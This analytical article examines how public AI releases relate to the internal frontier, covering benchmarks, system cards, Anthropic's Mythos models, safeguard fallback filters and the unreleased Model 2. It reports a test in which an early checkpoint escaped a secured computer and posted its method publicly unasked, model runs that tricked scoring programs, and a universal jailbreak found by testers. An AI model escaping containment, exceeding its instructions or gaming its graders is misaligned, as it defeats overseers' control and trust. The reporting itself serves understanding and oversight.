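# Do public AI releases show the state of the frontier? Unreleased models, benchmark tables and model cards

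## From a trained model to a public release: the stages and the documents

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders learn most of what they know about the models from the products, tables of test scores, and documents on abilities and risks that the companies release. The public frontier is the set of most capable models that outsiders can use at a given date, and the internal frontier is the set of most capable models that developers have at that date, released or not.

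Releases are an imperfect guide to the internal frontier. The public record understates what AI can do when a developer is already working with a stronger model than any it sells. It overstates what AI can do when a developer publishes scores for a version it never ships, or when a test no longer measures ability because it is too easy for the best models or they saw the answers in training. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know what happens to a model between training and release, and how the scores in a launch table are produced.

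### From pretraining to general release

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, code and images, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful by training it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where an automatic procedure rewards success. Developers save the weights at intervals throughout training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. One product name can cover several checkpoints of different ability, so a test score applies to the checkpoint tested and may not hold for others with the same name. Outsiders usually hear nothing at this point. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,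 2026) lists a new pretraining run among the facts that competitors could exploit if disclosed early.

Internal use can start before post-training ends. Anthropic said its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI said its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions (both cited by Charnock and colleagues). In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded that month at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

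Safety testing has no fixed place in the sequence. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos before giving staff wide access to it, and developers run further tests before a release. Some also let outside groups test their models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, or METR, a nonprofit in California that measures what AI systems can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such test of an OpenAI model. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way past the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert attack. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak its own testers had verified. AISI could not properly check that final configuration, so its finding applies only to an earlier one.

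In a restricted release, the developer gives access only to selected organisations. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Some models may get neither kind of release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as the systems are in service.

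### Three questions about any release

GPT-5.5 shows how much the answers to three questions can differ: what the best public model can do, what the best model in existence can do, and what a given user will get. People often treat an answer to one of these as an answer to all three.

Transformer reports that AISI found GPT-5.5, a public model, to be the most capable in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos, which the general public could not use, appeared to be about as capable and slightly better at carrying out an attack. On this one skill, then, the public frontier was close to the best model that AISI could compare it with. The comparison does not cover any model that the two companies had not shown to AISI. GPT-5.5 was also supposed to refuse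 ordinary customers who asked for help with such an attack, because OpenAI reserved those requests for users it had vetted. Other developers can instead use a safeguard fallback, in which a filter detects a sensitive request and passes it to a weaker model than the one named on the product.

Even the question about public models has no complete independent answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements updated as METR tests new models, warns against treating it as a full record of the most capable ones. In the summer of 2026, the page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as unmeasured. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also presents evidence on public models.

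Looking only at public models can mislead readers about how fast AI is advancing, as well as how capable it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that progress does not fit a steady trend with one jump at Mythos once Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart. He grants that public models alone support that interpretation.

### Unreleased models and internal deployment

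A company can keep a model unreleased without using it, or write most of its code with a model that is also available to the public. Writers on the subject have not always distinguished these situations. Stix and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to its developer. By that definition, a model's internal deployment ends on the day of its public launch, even if staff keep using it exactly as before.

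Charnock and colleagues reject the definition for that reason. They count a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure: AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems. They argue that the main concerns do not depend on whether only the developer can use the model. If a model edits the code that trains its successor, an outsider wants to know how much freedom it has and who checks the edits, and selling a public version does not change either answer. They prefer the term "unreleased model" for one that only the developer can use, and they have a separate concern that outsiders will struggle to judge what such a model can do, and therefore what damage a thief could do with it.

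Much of what Stix and colleagues feared was exclusivity, with companies pulling ahead in secret and cutting back their public releases to stay ahead. The newer vocabulary still covers that fear but gives it a separate name. It defines internal deployment more widely, as use by a developer's own staff and systems for real work, whether or not the public can also use the model. This wider definition also helps readers avoid the mistake of inferring from a company's heavy internal use of AI that it has a stronger model in reserve. A researcher who spends $2,400 a day on AI may be using a model that any customer could buy.

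### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

The documents that accompany releases grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which asked developers to publish a record of one to two pages with every trained model they released. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They wanted to address failures such as commercial face-recognition systems that could not detect the faces of darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the systems were in use. A model card would break test results down by group, state what the model was and was not for, and identify its version and how that version differed from earlier ones. The two sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. The proposal allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques secret.

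A few charts can show how well a smile detector performs, but a general-purpose model does thousands of things, some of them dangerous. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalCards* that the original model card template has no dedicated place for safety tests and does not tell developers to tie each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. Developers have filled part of this gap with much longer documents, usually called system cards, which cover capability tests, safeguards and internal governance as well as intended uses.

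A system card is still published with a particular model, so Charnock and colleagues note that work internal models do between releases, or that feeds into no particular product, may go unreported. A risk report addresses this gap by covering all of a company's models on a schedule. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises that its risk reports will include internally deployed models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones. Charnock and colleagues would like developers to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly.

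| Document | When it appears | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post with benchmark table | On the day of a release | The version and test settings that the developer chose, which may differ from the product's |
| System card | Usually with a release; occasionally for a model that the public cannot use | The checkpoints that the developer tested beforehand |
| Risk report | On a schedule, or after a major change | The developer's models as a group, including those in internal use |
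| Independent measurement | Often weeks after a general release | The version that the tester could reach, in the tester's own set-up |

The first three of these come from the developer. Charnock and colleagues concede that, under their own proposal, a company could understate what its internal models can do. Nobody outside the company could tell without access to those models. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a published statement leaves a record that regulators can later use against the company. Such a record offers some protection against false statements, but less against a company withholding information.

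### How a tester produces a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. To run a model on a benchmark, someone has to write the prompts, connect the model to any tools it may use, set a limit on how much it may write, and decide what happens when it fails. The software that does all this is called the harness (many authors call it a scaffold). Test-time compute is the computation the model uses to answer, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

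METR describes its routine for testing a new model in unusual detail. Its staff first try the model on a small practice set of tasks, pick the harness that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. This takes about a thousand runs, with limits on time and the amount of text. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the task, and human reviewers settle the doubtful cases. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A different choice at almost any of these steps could change the same model's result.

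For that reason, Dhar and colleagues want every score to be published with its benchmark, metric and prompting set-up. They tried to compile this information for three existing models. For one, a small model called Qwen3-4B-Base, they could give a metric for only five of eleven capability scores.

The marking rule alone can greatly change a model's score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has an even chance of solving any question on any attempt. With one attempt per question, its expected score is 50%. If it gets *k* attempts at each question, and one right answer is enough, it fails a question only when all *k* attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, that happens with probability (1/2)^*k*, so the expected score is 1 − (1/2)^*k*. With four attempts, this is 1 − 1/16, or about 94%.

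Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the benefit of retrying, because a model that misinterprets a question once tends to misinterpret it again. METR found that on tasks which take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the invented model behaves the same way, with a 50% chance of success per attempt on the mixed third. Its score on one attempt is still 50%, but extra attempts help much less and can never raise it above two-thirds.

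| Attempts per question | Score if attempts are independent | Score if a third always succeed and a third always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 66.5% |

Both columns also assume a marker who knows the right answer and can spot it among the attempts. A user seldom has an answer key. If the software picked one of the attempts at random, the score would drop back to 50%, and a selection method that picks out some of the right answers would score between 50% and 94%. Both figures can therefore be accurate for the same model. A score depends on the model, the harness, the test-time compute and the marking rule together, so a table that sets one company's best-of-eight score beside another's single-attempt score does not compare the models.

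### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the underlying idea, which comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on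 WeirdML. Only differences between models are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number also cannot show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Some of the inputs are developers' own figures, which Epoch AI admits may be cherry-picked, and it offsets them with its own tests and independent leaderboards. A model needs at least four usable scores to get an ECI, so a model that outsiders cannot test has none unless its developer publishes results. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, whose points are not interchangeable with ECI points. AECI uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, according to a web note titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

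METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%; an 80% horizon works the same way and is shorter. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and three hours for GPT-5. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for three hours. The estimates are also imprecise. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026),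 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He added that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A week later, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with more tasks and new testing software, and every estimate shifted somewhat, though generally within the earlier intervals.

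Both measures favour tidy work, because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and cites records of actual use inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter tasks. METR's own results give his argument some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of these useful.

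## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: internal use first, then limited access

Between February and June 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a model well ahead of anything it sold, then offered that model to selected organisations, and then sold the public a newer model of similar strength with filters on its most dangerous uses. The dates and scores Anthropic published let outsiders estimate how long the public frontier trailed the internal one, and by how much, which is seldom possible.

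### From 24 February to 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after it passed a 24-hour stress test. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the internal use before the announcement at six weeks or more. The "or more" is reasonable because the people training the model had arranged the stress test after already seeing signs of its strength.

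After the announcement, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. They joined through Project Glasswing, a programme for groups that maintain important software. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic launched a newer model in two configurations. It released Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and put Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and extra filters, on general sale.

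| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step | Who could use the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Wide internal use of an early Mythos Preview | – | Anthropic's staff, joined before April by some pilot users and outside testers |
| 7 April | Announcement of Mythos Preview | 42 | Selected organisations as well |
| 9 June | Launch of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 63 | Mythos 5: selected organisations; Fable 5: anyone |
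| 12 June | Suspension of both | 3 | No customers, until Anthropic restored access |

The last row shows that the public frontier can also move backward. Three days after both models appeared, Anthropic suspended access to them in a notice added to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It later announced their return.

In March 2026, Anthropic's customers could not use Mythos Preview or read a system card for it. METR, Epoch AI and some government bodies knew more because they tested the model before the announcement. From 7 April anyone could read the scores, but only the partners and testers could check them. From 9 June the public could try a model of this class, except in the areas that the filters cover.

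Anthropic admitted that it, too, had been unaware of the level of risk from earlier versions of the model when it first gave them to staff. It recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with those versions. In a test of one of them, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public-facing websites without being asked. Outsiders learned of the incidents only when Anthropic published the card.

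Anthropic's technical staff, who had Mythos Preview first, estimated in a company survey that it made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without any AI. But Anthropic estimated that its research as a whole sped up by less than a factor of two, because experiments also need computing power. When the company followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, the contributions tended to prove smaller than first claimed.

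Staff in February were using an early checkpoint, while the scores that Anthropic published in April come mostly from the final one. The 42 days in the table therefore run from the first internal use of one version to the publication of scores mostly for a later one. Staff also used Mythos 5 extensively before its launch, so the 63 days between the two launches do not measure how long Anthropic used Mythos 5 internally before launching it.

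### GPT-4's six months

Longer delays have happened. Pistillo (2026), citing OpenAI's system card in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reports that the company had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. If so, OpenAI already had the stronger model by about September 2022, before it introduced ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, that November.

Delaney and colleagues think such periods have become shorter. Their example is GPT-5, which they say had three weeks of safety testing, but they concede in a footnote that three weeks is only how long METR had the model before its release. OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Internal use before a launch has become routine. Pistillo finds signs of it for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

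The six months for GPT-4 ran until the public could use the model, but the six weeks for Mythos Preview ran only until the public could read about it. Comparing the two therefore makes the delay seem to have shrunk by three-quarters, which overstates the change. A fairer period for Mythos Preview runs from 24 February to 9 June, when the public got a model of comparable general ability. That is 105 days, or 15 weeks, against about 26 weeks for GPT-4. On 9 June the public still had no access to comparable ability in advanced cybersecurity work.

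### How far Mythos Preview was ahead

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and with the leading models of two competitors. Readers need both comparisons to judge the public frontier. The last column of the table below gives the better of the two competitors' scores.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best competitor listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to real software) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
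| SWE-bench Verified (an easier set of the same kind) | 93.9% | 80.8% | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (very hard academic questions) | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| USAMO 2026 (school olympiad proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |

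Mythos Preview improved most on Opus 4.6 in the olympiad test, by 55 points, but this is weak evidence of a lead over public models because GPT-5.4 was only 2.4 points behind. On GPQA Diamond it was level with the best competitor, though every model scored so near the maximum that the test could hardly have shown a difference. Mythos Preview was far ahead of every other model in coding, with a lead of 20 points over GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Nine weeks later, Fable 5, which anyone with an account could use, scored 80% on that test, slightly higher than the model Anthropic had withheld in April.

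These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company was fairly open about their weak points. Three AI models marked the olympiad proofs, and two of them were Anthropic's. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions. Anthropic also checked three SWE-bench sets and found signs in all of them that Mythos Preview had memorised some answers. Removing the suspect problems, at the filter setting Anthropic used for reference, narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation on that scale cannot explain a lead of 24 points.

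Anthropic also scored the model on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its earlier models and another to those of its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. A result of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast as before. The results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company split the series. The calculation used only a handful of models, and few existing tests were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic concluded that scores were rising faster than before but did not know whether the new pace would last. It attributed the change to advances by human researchers and shared the details only with its external reviewers.

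The change in cybersecurity was much larger. Anthropic had earlier used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in the Firefox browser, but the model turned those flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made a standard test of the task, and Mythos Preview produced a full working attack in 70.8% of 250 trials. The gain was smaller on CyberGym, from 67% to 83%. In that test, a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description.

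### The reasons for withholding it

Anthropic said it made this decision largely because of these abilities. The company reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. People can use the same skill to repair software or to attack it, so Anthropic chose to give access first to those who repair it.

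There are reasons to be sceptical. No rule required the restriction. Anthropic noted that it did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments, and judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. The company also had commercial motives for holding back. Fable 5 later went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Anthropic described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, so the older model must have cost more than $20 and $100. Computing capacity was also so short that Anthropic planned to remove even the cheaper Fable 5 from its subscription plans two weeks after launch. Calling a model too dangerous to release is flattering publicity, and a company with an expensive model and too few chips might have limited access anyway.

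The published tests also support a narrower claim than the headlines made. In the Firefox test, Anthropic switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack, and other defences. Nearly every successful attack relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. Outside testers found that the model could take over a small, weakly defended company network in a simulation, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

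On the other side, Anthropic's central claim concerned real flaws in real software, found under disclosure arrangements with its owners, and benchmarks were never the main evidence. The outside testers described their results as a lower bound because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could produce. In April, they had reported that the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. By June, AISI had seen Mythos Preview complete such an attack in three of ten attempts on its Cooling Tower test range.

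The June launch is the best test of the commercial explanation. By then Anthropic had a cheaper model and was ready to sell it to everyone. If cost had been the only obstacle in April, the company would have had little reason to filter cybersecurity requests in particular, especially when false alarms would irritate paying customers. It had also said in April that it hoped to release models of this class once it had strong enough safeguards, and it roughly did so. Cost may well have contributed to the April decision, but it does not explain which requests Anthropic chose to filter in June.

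A stronger objection is that withholding one model achieves little if competitors sell something similar, and the public GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on AISI's individual cybersecurity tasks. But GPT-5.5 did worse at building attacks. ExploitBench divides an attack on Google's V8 browser engine into 16 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 69% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, using the benchmark's standard harness, and warned that the results may not match public leaderboards.

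### How safeguard fallback works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models explains how the company separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 without training two models. For cybersecurity, a small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model trained for this purpose, and the two together determine whether to stop the exchange. Other filters cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training a rival on its answers, and work on building frontier language models. The last of these originally altered the model's abilities while it ran, but Anthropic replaced it with a handover like the others within two days of the launch.

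When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in the Claude apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a message saying so. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have turned on fallback to Opus 4.8. This setting affects test results. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests when it was set to block, but the company expects it to do about as well as Opus 4.8 with fallback on.

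Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch quickly, accepting that they would catch harmless requests, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Even so, more than 95% of sessions in its early data had no fallback.

The table sets the two configurations beside Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
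|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | – |
| ExploitBench (steps completed) | 78% | – | 40% | 69% |
| Firefox 147 (full working attacks) | 88.4% | – | 8.8% | 70.8% |
| CyberGym (flaws reproduced) | 83.8% | – | 78.1% | 83.1% |

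On ordinary coding, the filters lowered Fable 5's scores by half a point or less. On the Firefox test, without the filters, the same weights would produce a working attack ten times as often as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 customers do not get those answers. The filters intervened in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs. Anthropic inferred from this that Fable 5's cybersecurity results must be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, which is why the column has gaps. That inference is plausible, but the company did not publish a measured score to support it.

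Terminal-Bench is the interesting case in between, because some of its harmless tasks resemble hacking closely enough to set off the filters. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the trials. If those trials were of average difficulty, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does on the whole test, a simple weighted average would predict Fable 5's score:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

The actual score was 84.3, so fallback seems to lower the score by more than the difference between the two models would account for. Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task, or the filters may catch harder tasks than average. Some of the gap could also be due to chance.

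Mythos 5 was a modest advance on Mythos Preview. AISI tested early checkpoints and found the two models similar at cybersecurity overall. Mythos 5 never completed Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had completed three times. The launch on 9 June therefore mainly changed who could use a model of this strength, and for what. It did not show what else Anthropic had in development. For example, Anthropic has disclosed but not released a stronger model known as Model 2.

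### Which score to use

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasized the new access in its headline but also described the safeguards. Gizmodo wrote that Mythos had reached the public in "a considerably nerfed fashion". Axios' headline is nearly right for a web developer, who can expect results like those in the Fable 5 column. People who test company networks for a living will find Gizmodo's description right. The Opus 4.8 column shows what they can expect, unless their software connects to Fable 5 on its default settings, in which case they can expect a refusal.

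A government official assessing what a thief, or a partner with full access, could do with the model needs the Mythos 5 column. Fable 5's results would badly understate the danger, because the filters are separate from the weights and would not restrict a stolen copy.

Anthropic labelled its scores correctly, but readers can still mix them up. Only four tests in its summary table have results for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The table gives only a Mythos 5 score for Humanity's Last Exam and only a Fable 5 score for FrontierCode, a demanding coding test. On the harder questions of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, it lists 46.1% for Mythos 5 and has no entry for Fable 5. A Fable 5 customer who asked similar questions would mostly get answers from Opus 4.8, which scored 40%.

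Public rankings make the problem worse because they usually give each entry a single number. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) said the June release ranked first on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis produces by combining many tests into one score. The same line also listed leading results in cybersecurity, which the public version does not deliver.

Some rankings include entries marked "with fallback", and people disagree about whether these belong in a list of models. The case for including them is that customers buy the whole product, including the filters and the substitute model. Counting every blocked question as a failure would treat caution as inability, and leaving the product out would hide one of the best on the market. The case against is that the score reflects two models and a filter, so it can change while the main model stays the same. Fable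 5's blocked requests go to the most recent Opus model, so its score could rise when Anthropic releases a better Opus or narrows the filters, as it has said it intends to. The score also depends on the mix of questions. Fallback occurred in about a fifth of Terminal-Bench trials but in fewer than a twentieth of ordinary sessions, so an index with many command-line tasks would understate what most customers get.

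The objections are tolerable in a ranking used to compare products, as long as it includes the test date and the share of questions the substitute answered. The model without its filters is the better entry for tracking how capable AI models are becoming, even though most readers of the ranking will never be able to use it.

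## Anthropic's Model 2: a stronger model disclosed but not released

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it calls Model 2 in a 186-page risk report covering the period to 15 July. Model 2 is stronger than Mythos 5, the best model that even Anthropic's selected partners could use. Staff use Model 2 heavily, and the company has no plans to release it. Outsiders know it only from a few scores and descriptions in the report.

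Anthropic describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed Model 1, which is about as capable as the two Mythos models and which it does not expect to use widely. Models 1 and 2 are both unreleased, but Anthropic uses only Model 2 heavily in-house. Researchers use it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

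Model 2 has not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group, in parts of the company with better controls, after a short review that consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. The evidence in such early reviews comes largely from older checkpoints, as thezvi notes.

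### A lead of 1.5 points on AECI

Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A rough way to convert that gap into time is to divide it by the rate at which the best models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has recently grown by 14 to 15 points a year.

1.5 ÷ 15 = 0.100 years, or about 37 days

1.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.107 years, or about 39 days

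That is a little over a month, and thezvi gets about the same figure. This is an estimate of how long the frontier would normally take to gain 1.5 points, not how long Anthropic has had Model 2 or how long the public will wait for a model as good.

The calculation is rough because it applies an ECI speed to AECI points, and Anthropic calls its index an "internal fork" of ECI, with its own scale. Using the speed at which AECI has risen would avoid this mismatch, but that speed depends on where one splits the series into earlier and recent models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the speeds before and after each of the three splits that Anthropic tried, and the table applies them to the 1.5 points.

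| Speed used | Points a year | Time equivalent of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, recent frontier | 14–15 | 37–39 days |
| AECI, before the split (all three versions) | 14.8–15.7 | 35–37 days |
| AECI, after a split at Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 | 28.8–29.6 | 18–19 days |
| AECI, after a split at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 8 days |

The first two rows nearly agree, so the difference between the scales may matter less than the choice of period. The last row depends heavily on the single jump to Mythos Preview, and few people would expect that speed to last. But if progress has doubled in speed, Model 2's lead is worth about half as many days.

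A second problem is that the 1.5-point figure is uncertain. The Next Web describes the error bars as wide, and the formula behind the index shows why. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.2, close to that of ARC-AGI in Epoch AI's example. If the weaker of two models scores 50% on it, a model 1.5 points stronger should score about 57%. If the benchmark is so easy that the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one should score about 96%. On a hundred questions, that is one more right answer, which could easily be luck. Most of the available benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview, so they provide little evidence about how stronger models rank.

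*Over eight months of progress in two* puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 on the index and Mythos Preview at about 161, using values read off Anthropic's graph. That jump is more than five times Model 2's lead over Mythos 5. Anthropic likewise wrote that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for internal work but not a leap of that kind.

### A lead of 12.5 points on CoBench

Anthropic's other measure, CoBench, consists of problems from the company's own work that its staff have since solved. The model has to find the root cause of each problem, and its score is the share it diagnoses correctly. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. The results below come from thezvi's account of the report.

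| Model | CoBench | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | +4.5 points |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | – |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | +12.5 points |

Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%. Model 2 scores 22 points below that. It closes more than a third of the gap from Mythos 5 to the 85% mark, but only about a quarter of the gap from Mythos Preview. The test is narrower than that mark might suggest, because it covers working out why something went wrong but not deciding what is worth trying, which is also part of a researcher's job.

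Leaving out the easy problems keeps the test useful for stronger models but also magnifies the differences between them. In a hypothetical set of 200 problems, every model solves the same 100. If one model solves 12 more of the rest than another, it leads by 6 percentage points on the full set and by 12 once the easy problems are removed. The filter should also have put Mythos Preview at a particular disadvantage, since it removed the problems that model solved most reliably, rather than those that other models solved most reliably. Mythos Preview still beat Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described in June as the most capable model it had ever trained.

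That reversal is the simplest reason the CoBench lead cannot be converted into months. The conversion requires a rate of progress, but of the only two models here with public launch dates, the later one scored 4.5 points lower than the one launched 63 days earlier. Dividing the 12.5-point lead by that negative rate would give a meaningless negative number of months.

Placing CoBench on the ECI scale does not settle the size of the gap, because CoBench has no fitted slope. On that scale, the gap in capability between two models equals the difference in their log-odds of success divided by the benchmark's slope. For scores of 62.8% and 50.3%, the log-odds differ by about 0.51. With a slope like ARC-AGI's, 0.2, Model 2 would be about 2.5 index points ahead, or two months at Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress. With a shallower slope like WeirdML's, about 0.08, it would be about 6 points ahead,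 or five months. The same arithmetic would put Mythos 5 one to two index points *behind* Mythos Preview, which contradicts Anthropic's own ranking. CoBench measures something that the general index does not capture well, so months of general progress are the wrong unit for it.

How far ahead Model 2 is depends on what is measured. It is slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on a broad index but well ahead on diagnosing problems in Anthropic's own research, where the two Mythos models also rank in the opposite order.

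### A specialist for internal work?

According to thezvi, both results may be right because Model 2 may be a specialist. He guesses that Anthropic chose not to give it a full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work, and that AECI therefore underestimates its lead. A model trained mainly to help AI researchers could improve a lot at that job but hardly at all on an index that averages over many subjects.

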